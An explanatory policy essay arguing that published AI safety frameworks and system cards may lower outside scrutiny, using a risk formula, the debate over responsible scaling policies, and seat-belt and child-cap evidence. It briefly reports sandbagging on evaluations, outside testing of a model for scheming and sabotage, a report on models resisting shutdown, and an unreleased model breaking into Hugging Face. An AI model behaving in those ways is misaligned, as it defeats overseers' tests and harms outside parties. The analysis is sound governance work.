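# How published AI safety policies can raise risk by lowering outside scrutiny

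## What AI companies publish about safety, and who checks it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish two kinds of safety document. A safety framework is a company-wide policy that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is released with a particular model and describes the company's tests of it, its known faults and its safeguards. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

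Managers at AI companies use published safety policies to decide whether a model is fit to release. For most people outside a company, these policies are the main source of information about how it handles danger. Some readers may watch the company more closely because they know what it promised, while others may relax because a policy exists. Whether publication makes the world safer depends partly on which response is stronger, and that depends on what the policies contain and who can check them.

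### One model's path through a safety framework

To see how the parts of a framework fit together, suppose a company has adopted OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) word for word and is training a model, Heron, that looks unusually good at finding faults in software.

The company chose which dangers to track before Heron existed. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A danger qualifies only if the model could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be measurable, it must not have been possible with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or irreparable. Most harms that chatbots cause their users do not meet these criteria, and OpenAI deals with them elsewhere.

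For each danger, the company sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, Heron reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

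Staff then run evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do, during development and before release. The hard part is elicitation, which means getting the model to show everything it is capable of. A clumsy prompt can produce a low score that is mistaken for evidence of safety. A model may also do worse on a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case the company must find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Full elicitation was the rarest of the nine common elements that METR looked for, appearing in seven of the twelve frameworks.

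If Heron scores High, OpenAI must guard the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone who copies them can run the model. It must also build safeguards against misuse before releasing Heron to the public, and safeguards against misalignment, meaning Heron pursuing aims its makers did not intend, before using it widely in-house. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision, but nobody outside the company and its board has a vote. Google DeepMind has a similar arrangement. A 2026 analysis, *Google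 DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the company still relied on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

If Heron reaches Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company writes that standard itself, so it has a large say in how long the halt lasts. OpenAI has since announced, in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), that a real model, Astra, was its first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that it needed stronger safeguards.

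Anthropic would treat Heron differently. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. Hacking ability alone does not cross any of them. The conditions for halting differ too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of the policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. In the current version, the promise to delay depends on competitors. It applies when Anthropic has a model able to automate AI research and clearly leads the field, or when every rival with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic may pause in other circumstances but does not promise to.

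The last part of a framework is the procedure for changing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it does not have to give advance notice or get consent from anyone outside the company. The policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Of those five, the February version was a complete rewrite and some of the others made only small clarifications.

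### What a system card adds

A framework covers models that do not exist yet, while a system card reports what a company found when it tested an existing one. The framework in force when Anthropic published its cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had a threshold for automating AI research. Someone who read only the framework would have seen a clear line between models that had crossed the threshold and models that had not. In the cards, however, Anthropic conceded that it was becoming hard to rule out confidently that a model had crossed it. Anthropic (2026) repeats this point in the public log of its policy and adds that the judgment required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

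The company that built the model writes the card, but outside groups often supply some of the findings. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes how the testing organisation checked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with earlier models and with unfinished versions of itself. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, they examined, among other things, whether the model could carry out cyberattacks or help to plan laboratory work. The company still decides who gets early access, and it edits the document where most readers will see the results.

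Anthropic publishes a third kind of document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. It covers all the models the company has released and some that only its staff use. Anthropic must explain in the report why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company may redact passages to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It must obtain an outside review if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for an outside review.

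### From the White House to the frameworks now in force

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find faults, giving priority to biological and cyber risks. They also promised to protect model weights, share safety findings with one another, publish more about what their models could and could not do, and develop ways to identify AI-made sound and images. The commitments did not cover how test results should affect the decision to release a model, or when a company should let anyone download its weights. Ee and O'Brien thought it an open question whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

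The frameworks partly filled the first of those gaps. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September that year. OpenAI published a trial version of its own on 18 December. The entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, summarises it. Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024.

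Four days later the practice became almost an industry norm. At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and by METR's count four more have joined since. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them and, in the extreme case, commit not to develop or deploy a model at all. The signatories also agreed to be open about how they did this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Their only promise about the role of outsiders was to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the frameworks.

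The table lists the frameworks of the largest companies. The dates for Google DeepMind come from the version list in its *Frontier Safety*, and the last four rows come from METR's survey.

| Company | Framework | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 |
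| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | as listed in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | as listed in December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | as listed in December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | as listed in December 2025 |

OpenAI appears twice because it wrote its second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the new rules in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's own approach, and that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework, which it no longer thought suited the systems it was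 building. OpenAI was still applying it when it classified Astra two weeks later.

### Who watches from outside

Seven groups outside the companies are in a position to check them, restrain them or guard against their products.

| Outsiders | What they can do | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Demand records, inspect, impose fines, where a law gives them the power | Published documents, and whatever the law or the company lets them request |
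| Legislators | Hold hearings, introduce and pass bills | Published documents, testimony, press reports |
| Courts | Order a company to hand over records, award damages, forbid a practice | Internal records, but only once someone sues, and often long after the event |
| Users | Double-check answers, withhold private information, stop using a product | How the product behaves, and the system card if they read it |
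| Business customers | Run their own trials, limit what staff may do with a model, put safety terms in contracts | Results of those trials, and what the supplier discloses |
| Independent researchers | Test models and publish the faults they find | Released models, and unreleased ones by invitation |
| Journalists | Question companies, publish what insiders tell them | Published documents, and whatever their sources pass on |

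Legislators and courts have the strongest powers on this list, but they tend to get little information, or get it late. Researchers can see much more, on terms the company sets. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both arrangements are third-party assessment, meaning testing or auditing by people who do not work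 for the company. The company's leadership still decides whether to release a model.

Users and customers can protect themselves only from products they use. Constantin reports that while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Using ChatGPT carefully would not have protected anyone from that.

A published framework can also give outsiders something specific to ask about. In September 2025 Google added "harmful manipulation" to the risks in its framework, meaning the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Axios asked what Google was doing to limit the danger (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). A spokesperson replied that the company was tracking the capability and had developed new tests for it, some with human participants. The reply described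 measuring the danger but not limiting it, which readers could notice because Axios printed both the question and the answer.

Outside vigilance is the effort that people in these seven groups put into checking a company, restraining it or protecting themselves from its products. Nobody can observe effort directly, but it leaves countable traces, such as an inspector's visit, a bill, a researcher's test of a model, an employer's limit on what staff may type into a chatbot, or a reporter's question. Opinions are excluded because a legislator may tell a pollster that she trusts AI companies more than she did last year and still introduce the same bill.

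The number of outside checks can also be a misleading measure of scrutiny. One inspector with access to internal records may learn more than a hundred reporters who receive the same prepared statement. Researchers may also shift their effort from one danger to another. Suppose a researcher reads in a system card that the company has already tested whether a model helps with biological weapons, so she spends the month studying a danger the card leaves out. The number of outside tests for biological weapons falls by one, though she is working as hard as before. It would fall by the same amount if she took the month off. A fall in one kind of check is therefore evidence of lower vigilance only if other checks have not replaced it.

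## The argument, its premises and the condition under which it holds

Suppose a legislator is drafting a bill to send inspectors into AI companies, and the company training Heron publishes a safety framework. The legislator reads it, decides the problem is under control and turns to a different bill. The company goes on testing its models exactly as before. If the inspectors would have found dangers that the company missed, publishing the framework has made the world less safe, even if everything in it is true.

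The general argument has three premises:

- Publishing a safety framework or system card lowers outside vigilance.
- The company's conduct improves little or not at all.
- The lost vigilance would have reduced risk.

The conclusion depends on all of the premises. If outsiders do not reduce their scrutiny, even an empty policy does no harm. If they do, the company may become careful enough to make up for the lost checks. A legislator who abandons a bill that would have been useless also does no harm. The argument does not depend on motive, so it can apply to a company that never meant to mislead anyone.

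Publication could instead lower risk. The legislator might read the framework, see that nobody outside the company checks the tests, and add a clause to her bill. Having promised a test in public, the company's staff might run it when they would otherwise have skipped it. Both outcomes are plausible, and people who work on AI safety have disagreed since 2023 about which one to expect.

### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

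Supporters of the first safety frameworks called them responsible scaling policies. Scaling means building more capable models by using more data and computing power.

*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023) is one of the fullest early defences of these policies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had helped to refine the idea and was urging companies to adopt it. He argued that outsiders can do little with a vague promise to be careful, but once a company names the test result that would make it stop, they can argue that the threshold is too high or the safeguards too weak, and press for something better. If he is right, publishing a policy makes outsiders more vigilant.

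In his own post, Christiano praised Anthropic's policy for setting concrete thresholds, but complained that the tests were rough, that nobody had worked out how outsiders would audit the company's security, and that Anthropic could change the policy with only its board's approval. He could not have made those complaints about an unpublished plan. He was watching AI companies closely before any of them had a policy, though, so his response is weak evidence about what a legislator or a customer would do.

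Christiano's critics were worried about people who would never read the thresholds. One reader who replied to him wrote that the policies create "a perception of safety (instead of actually ensuring safety)" and distract from efforts to prevent harm by law. In the comments on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, another reader predicted that the public would take "responsible scaling policy" to mean that pushing ahead was as safe as it could be. This reader thought supporters actually meant that companies were taking huge risks because politicians had failed to coordinate. Christiano partly agreed about the name, writing that calling scaling "responsible" would be bad if it gave people a false sense of security, and that objecting to the word was reasonable if private companies were causing a 1 per cent risk of human extinction.

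These claims are compatible, since specialists could watch more closely while everyone else pays less attention. But the policies could also weaken specialists' scrutiny. A comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*, another early defence of the policies, raised the possibility that concrete proposals would draw researchers towards the dangers they already know how to measure. They would then overestimate how much they understood and stop looking for other dangers. In that case, outsiders could run more tests but be less likely to find an unfamiliar danger.

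In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer published the most detailed criticism of the documents themselves, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The essay appeared in a series that presents its authors' own views, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. The three writers examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none described how to estimate the risk that would remain after the safeguards were in place, or stated how much remaining risk the company would accept. NASA, by comparison, often publishes both its estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt.

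As part of their method, Collman and colleagues restored words that they thought the companies had left out. Anthropic had written that a set of safeguards was appropriate for all its current models, and they inserted "we believe". Google DeepMind had referred to models that "pose risks of severe harm", and they changed this to models that the company assesses to pose such risks. The insertions matter because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, so a test result is only a lower limit on the model's ability. The researchers found that several companies treated it as the true level.

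Collman and colleagues also found a contradiction in Anthropic's policy of March 2025. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. Elsewhere in the policy, it promised to make a compelling case that the dangers it was not testing for posed no substantial risk. Someone who read only the second passage would conclude that the list of dangers was complete, although the first passage shows that it was not. The researchers rightly gave Anthropic credit for admitting this gap.

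If frameworks express more confidence than companies have earned, readers who trust them will relax more than they should. The essay supports the claim of unearned confidence well, but it contains no evidence about how many readers trust the frameworks. Its authors became more alarmed after reading five of them, though they already thought that superhuman AI would most likely end in disaster.

### Whether conduct changes, and what happens to the law

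Defenders expected the policies to change what companies do as well as what outsiders know. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained how in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment pairs a capability threshold with the safeguards it requires. In his main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggested that "substantial" might mean more than 10 per cent. A company with such a model would have to ensure that a determined user could not get the advice out of it and that terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A company that could not do both should not keep the model at all.

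Karnofsky thought people who disagree about AI could still agree to this kind of commitment. Someone who thinks the capability will arrive next year will expect the commitment to produce strong protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect the company to pay only for some tests. The commitment also gives managers a date to work towards. If they expect the dangerous model in two years, they know when the protections have to be ready and can hire people now.

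The critics answer that the company decides whether the condition has been met, and can rewrite the commitment if it becomes inconvenient. Collman and colleagues pointed to Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, in which the company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. No other company had made that promise, and Anthropic dropped it from a later version. The change shows that a company can withdraw a promise, but not that Anthropic had stopped preparing for a pause or that the promise had no effect while it lasted.

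Both sides agreed that voluntary policies would not be enough. Karnofsky wrote that nobody should expect them to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that governments should eventually regulate AI developers more strictly than the developers would regulate themselves. He thought early commitments could include escape clauses, letting a careful company drop its commitments if a reckless one was about to overtake it. Christiano had estimated that very good policies might cut the risk from AI tenfold, but he explained in the comments on his post that this assumed international regulation of AI development.

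The dispute was therefore largely about whether voluntary policies make good laws more or less likely. Christiano thought they make good laws more likely, because they show governments what companies already do and make it respectable to demand serious precautions. He added that he would have "significant reservations" about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder. He therefore accepted the logic of the argument against publication but rejected its first premise, at least as applied to legislators.

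In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the company's policy, described the sequence he hoped for. Companies would promise to stop at certain capabilities until they could show that continuing was safe, and governments would then turn those promises into binding rules for everyone. He thought governments were very good at dealing with an industry in which 80 per cent of companies have accepted safety standards and the rest are pressing ahead without them, because the solution is obvious. Karnofsky imagined a similar course, in which companies would spend one or two years publishing commitments and finding out which tests were practical. Formal standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation might begin after about two years.

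Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI policy, described another way voluntary commitments could gain legal force without a new law in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit in February 2025. When a court has to decide whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. If most AI developers test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons before releasing them, a developer that skips the test may struggle to show that it took reasonable care. Wildeford also argued that safety rules in aviation grew out of practices that airlines first adopted voluntarily. In the meantime, he argued, companies would keep their promises to protect their reputations, but only if governments and the public were paying attention.

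That last condition is the weak point in Wildeford's case, because promises that make people pay less attention also weaken the pressure that is supposed to make companies keep them. A reader replied to him that even a brief false sense of safety was dangerous when the technology was moving so fast, and that voluntary commitments might therefore be counterproductive, not merely ineffective. Wildeford had himself explained that time matters because a catastrophe caused by AI might leave nobody able to pass a law afterwards, whereas Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse in Austin killed 78 people in 1911.

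Some of the defenders later became less hopeful. Karnofsky, in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote that the political will to slow AI down was well short of what he had hoped for, and that some of the project's founding hopes "look untenable now". Another defender wrote there that the plan had always relied on the policies becoming regulation, and that this was now extremely unlikely. In February 2026 Anthropic said its policy had pushed it to build better filters against misuse and had encouraged other companies and some governments to follow, but conceded that safety had gained little traction with the US federal government. None of this shows that the policies caused the lack of political will. Karnofsky thought the same lack of will counted even more heavily against those who had campaigned for an immediate pause.

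### Four ideas that resemble false reassurance

Safetywashing means a company presenting itself as safer than it is, though people in this dispute often use the word for everything they dislike about a weak policy. Safetywashing and false reassurance can each occur without the other. Suppose a company relabels its spam filter as a defence against terrorism and issues a press release. Reporters recognise the exaggeration and start asking harder questions. This is safetywashing, but outside vigilance has risen, so there is no false reassurance. The legislator who dropped her bill after reading an accurate framework was falsely reassured, although nobody had exaggerated anything.

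Wildeford discusses safetywashing together with backtracking, and his example is closer to backtracking. In 2018, after employees protested, Google announced that it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew that commitment in 2025. Google may have been sincere when it made the promise, but the lasting effect on outside vigilance depends on whether anyone who relaxed in 2018 started watching again in 2025.

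A symbolic policy is one that a company formally adopts without changing its practice. For example, a company might require a safety officer to sign a form before any model is released, while officers sign it on the morning of each release without looking at the test results. The policy is symbolic whether or not outsiders know about the form. A symbolic policy does harm, however, only when outsiders believe the company follows it. If a journalist exposes the practice, regulators may watch the company more closely than they did before the rule existed.

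Moral hazard arises when someone takes more risk because somebody else will bear part of the loss. It doesn't require the person taking the risk to hold a mistaken belief. If an insurer agrees to pay for any damage that Heron causes, the company may release it a month early, knowing exactly how dangerous it is. Similarly, after outsiders relax, the company's managers could notice that nobody is checking and cut a test whose absence will mostly hurt other people. The managers would understand the situation even though the outsiders had been falsely reassured.

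Risk compensation, which means taking less care because you believe you are better protected, can be reasonable. Suppose a hospital uses a model to suggest drug doses, and the model is wrong once in 100 answers. Pharmacists check half of the answers and catch every mistake in that half, so 50 mistakes reach patients in every 10,000 answers. The company then releases a better model that is wrong once in 1,000 answers, and the pharmacists cut their checking to a tenth. Nine mistakes now reach patients, compared with five if the pharmacists had kept checking half. The reduced checking lets through four of the 45 mistakes that the new model could have prevented, an offset of about 9 per cent, but patients are still much safer than before.

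Now suppose the company changes only the system card, and the model is still wrong once in 100 answers. The pharmacists believe the card and check a tenth of the answers, so 90 mistakes get through. This is false reassurance, and also what the economist Kip Viscusi called the lulling effect, in which people take less care because they overrate what a safety measure does. The pharmacists check the same number of answers in both cases, so an observer would need to know whether the model had improved to tell the cases apart.

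### When the loss outweighs the gain

The same comparison can be made for a whole company. Take some hazard, such as the harm that Heron would do if nobody took any precautions, and call its size 1. The company removes a share *a* of it. Outsiders then remove a share *v* of whatever the company has left. The remaining risk is:

(1 − *a*)(1 − *v*)

Now the company publishes a policy. Its own share rises by *A* and the outsiders' share falls by *V*, so the remaining risk becomes:

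(1 − *a* − *A*)(1 − *v* + *V*)

Publication has raised the risk if the second expression is larger than the first. Dividing both by (1 − *a* − *A*)(1 − *v*) and subtracting 1 from each side turns that into a simple condition:

*V* / (1 − *v*) > *A* / (1 − *a* − *A*)

The left side is the proportional increase in the danger that outsiders let through. The right side is the company's improvement relative to the danger it still leaves. *v* stands for the danger that outsiders remove, not how hard they work. If a legislator drops an inspection scheme that would have found nothing, her effort falls but *v* is zero. The third premise enters the formula through this definition of *v*.

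Suppose the company removes half of the hazard at the start and outsiders remove 40 per cent of the rest. The remaining risk is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. The table gives the remaining risk under different assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What happens after publication | *a* | *v* | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| The policy is symbolic and outsiders relax | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
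| The company improves and outsiders relax | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| The company improves, outsiders relax, and the company then slips | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.315 |
| The policy is symbolic and outsiders watch more closely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The company improves and outsiders watch more closely | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If a policy is symbolic, *A* is zero and any loss of effective vigilance raises the risk. With a real improvement of 0.1, outsiders can relax their vigilance by up to 0.15 before the risk is higher than it was without the policy.

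That margin depends on the company keeping up its improvement when fewer people are watching. The fourth row of the table shows a case where it does not. Here outside checks both catch dangers directly and give the company a reason to be careful, so *a* falls by half a point for every point that *v* falls. The company is still more careful than it was before publication, at 0.55 instead of 0.50, but the remaining risk rises from 0.30 to 0.315. In this case *v* can fall by only about 0.08 before the policy does net harm, roughly half the earlier margin. How strongly companies respond to scrutiny therefore matters almost as much as how strongly outsiders respond to a policy.

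The result also depends on how vigilant outsiders were to begin with. Suppose they had been removing 80 per cent of the risk the company left. The risk would have started at 0.10, and the same improvement of 0.1 with the same relaxation of 0.1 would raise it to 0.12. If they had been removing only 10 per cent, the risk would have started at 0.45 and fallen to 0.40. The argument is therefore stronger the more effective an industry's outside checks are, because outsiders cannot withdraw checks they never made. This helps the defenders, since there was little outside checking of AI companies in 2023. Critics can reply that the important loss is the checks that would have been created later, so the answer depends on what one thinks would have happened without the policies.

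A policy can cause false reassurance without causing net harm. When the company improves, each outside check has less left to catch, so some checkers can reasonably move to other work. Suppose that the cost of each additional check rises in proportion to the amount of checking already done. If outsiders were right to remove 40 per cent of the remaining risk when *a* was 0.5, they would be right to remove 32 per cent when it is 0.6. The company's improvement justifies this fall of 8 percentage points, and any further fall is false reassurance. But until the fall reaches 15 points, the world is still safer than it was before publication. Complacency below that limit therefore does not mean that the company should have withheld the policy.

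The formula assumes that outsiders catch the same proportion of the remaining danger whatever the company does, but if they mostly repeat the company's own tests, they will catch a smaller proportion as the company improves. The formula also treats the size of the hazard as fixed. The hazard would grow if, as critics of the word "scaling" feared, a respectable policy helped companies to keep building more powerful models. A 10 per cent increase would raise the 0.28 in the third row to 0.308, which is worse than the starting point. Nobody has measured *a* or *v* for an AI company. Evidence can show which way each of them moved after publication, and sometimes roughly how far, but not their exact values.

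### The choice of baseline

The table compares each outcome with the situation before the company published anything. This baseline is the easiest to describe, but people in the dispute often had others in mind.

Christiano wrote that he had mostly seen people propose voluntary policies where the most likely alternative was less action. A company that does not publish a serious policy may publish a vague one instead. If the vague policy is symbolic and reassures people just as much, the remaining risk is 0.35, and a real policy that lowers it to 0.28 looks like a large improvement. The same policy looks like a small improvement compared with publishing no policy, which leaves a risk of 0.30.

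Critics were more likely to compare a voluntary policy with a binding law. Suppose a good law would bring the remaining risk down to 0.15 and, without any voluntary policy, has a 50 per cent chance of passing. To avoid counting legislators' effort twice, *v* now excludes it. Before the company publishes, the risk is 0.30 without a law, so the expected risk is the average of 0.30 and 0.15, or 0.225. After it publishes the real policy, the risk without a law is 0.28. If the policy also reassures legislators and the chance of a law drops to 40 per cent, the expected risk is 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.228. The policy then raises the expected risk slightly, even though it lowers the risk if no law passes. If it instead raises the chance of a law to 60 per cent, the expected risk falls to 0.202.

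A difference of a few percentage points in the probabilities is thus enough to change the conclusion, and nobody could have estimated them that accurately in 2023. Christiano's claim that the policies would help regulation and his critics' claim that they would hinder it were both forecasts. Their disagreement has since become easier to study, because laws have passed or failed and legislators have given their reasons.

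The baseline also affects how critics should treat companies. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's post worried that detailed criticism of the companies that had published policies would teach all companies to disclose and do as little as possible. The participant suggested that anyone who criticises a company's policy should also name prominent companies that have none, and say that having no policy is worse. That advice suited 2023, when Anthropic was almost alone in having a policy. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, so the useful comparisons for them are between demanding and lax frameworks, and between frameworks that companies write for themselves and rules that others write for them.

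## Do people take less care when they believe they are protected?

The argument's first premise rests on the idea that people take less care once they feel safer. Economists and psychologists have tested this idea since the 1970s on drivers, parents and cyclists. They usually measure the offset, which is the share of a safety gain that reduced care undoes. If the offset exceeds 100 per cent, the safety measure does net harm.

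### Car safety rules and seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers fit seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman compared road deaths under the new rules with the number he would have expected from economic and other trends. He concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in a chapter of the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He thought the rules had saved people inside cars, but that more dangerous driving had killed about as many pedestrians and others outside them.

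If a crash is less likely to kill you, it can be reasonable to accept a slightly higher chance of having one in order to arrive sooner, so Peltzman didn't think drivers were making a mistake. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) called his evidence broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking", which is a much weaker claim than a full offset.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed Peltzman's conclusion, citing several studies in which seat belts and redesigned cars had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Yet when Graham and Garber (1984) returned to the question in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, many researchers still held that the federal standards had saved no lives. The question was hard to settle because the standards applied to the whole country, so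 nobody could observe the same years without them. Peltzman had to predict how many people would have died without the standards, and his conclusion depended on the accuracy of that prediction.

Seat-belt laws provided a better test because American states adopted them at different times. New York was the first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state but New Hampshire had one. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared belt use and road deaths across all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They counted deaths inside cars separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's belt doesn't protect people outside the car, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths outside cars should rise as more drivers wear them.

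Earlier studies of this kind had contradictory results. In some, deaths outside cars rose after a belt law. In others, wearing belts seemed to go with more deaths inside cars as well, which is hard to believe because belts prevent 40 to 50 per cent of deaths among front-seat passengers in a crash. Cohen and Einav suspected that the researchers had reversed cause and effect, because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. They therefore used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. With this correction, deaths inside cars fell as belt use rose, and the effect on people outside cars was not statistically significant. When they applied the same correction to some of the earlier analyses that had linked belts to careless driving, that effect was no longer significant either.

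A statistically insignificant effect could still be real but too small to detect. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save between 1,500 and 3,000 people a year. About 5,000 people outside cars were dying annually, so careless driving would have to raise those deaths by 30 to 60 per cent to cancel the gain. A rise that large would probably have been visible in 15 years of data. A rise of 5 per cent, or 250 deaths, might have been missed, and it would offset 8 to 17 per cent of the lives saved.

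Careless drivers also kill themselves and their passengers, and the estimate of lives saved already includes those deaths. The federal government had expected the same increase in belt use to save 5,536 people. If carelessness explained the whole shortfall, it would have offset between 46 and 73 per cent of the expected reduction in deaths inside cars. It probably explains only part of the shortfall, because cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law and have fewer crashes in which a belt could protect them.

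The main result has held up. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Anderson and colleagues updated the estimates in 2023. They found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among people in cars.

### Child-resistant caps

Viscusi found a much larger offset from child-resistant caps, which the US Food and Drug Administration began to require on aspirin and some other drugs in 1972. Aspirin poisonings among young children continued on their earlier trend. Poisonings from painkillers in general rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980, and growing sales could not account for 47 per cent of the rise. Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, a blog post, reproduces these figures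 from Viscusi's 1984 paper. Viscusi attributed about 3,500 extra poisonings a year to the rule, which would put the offset above 100 per cent.

Viscusi's explanation was that parents decide how careful to be with all their bottles together, rather than one at a time. A family that keeps its aspirin on a high shelf probably keeps its other bottles there too. When the aspirin gets a safety cap, the family may move them all to the kitchen counter, including those with ordinary lids. Viscusi thought it possible but unlikely that fully rational parents would produce so large an effect. He concluded that the caps had led parents to overestimate how well their children were protected, and he reported a similar pattern for prescription drugs and cleaning products.

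The blog post reports the 3,500 poisonings as 3,500 deaths, which cannot be right. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, 58 children under five died after swallowing aspirin or its substitutes in 1970, and 18 in 1978. Reports to poison centres of young children swallowing these drugs fell by 65 per cent after the packaging law.

These falls alone do not refute Viscusi, who accepted that aspirin poisoning was declining and denied only that the caps had sped up the decline. The CDC's figures for products the law did not cover are stronger evidence against him. Emergency-room visits by children who had swallowed these products rose from 3.2 to 3.3 per 1,000. If parents had become careless about everything in the house, the rise should have been larger. But the category is much broader than painkillers, so a real increase in one part of it could be hard to see.

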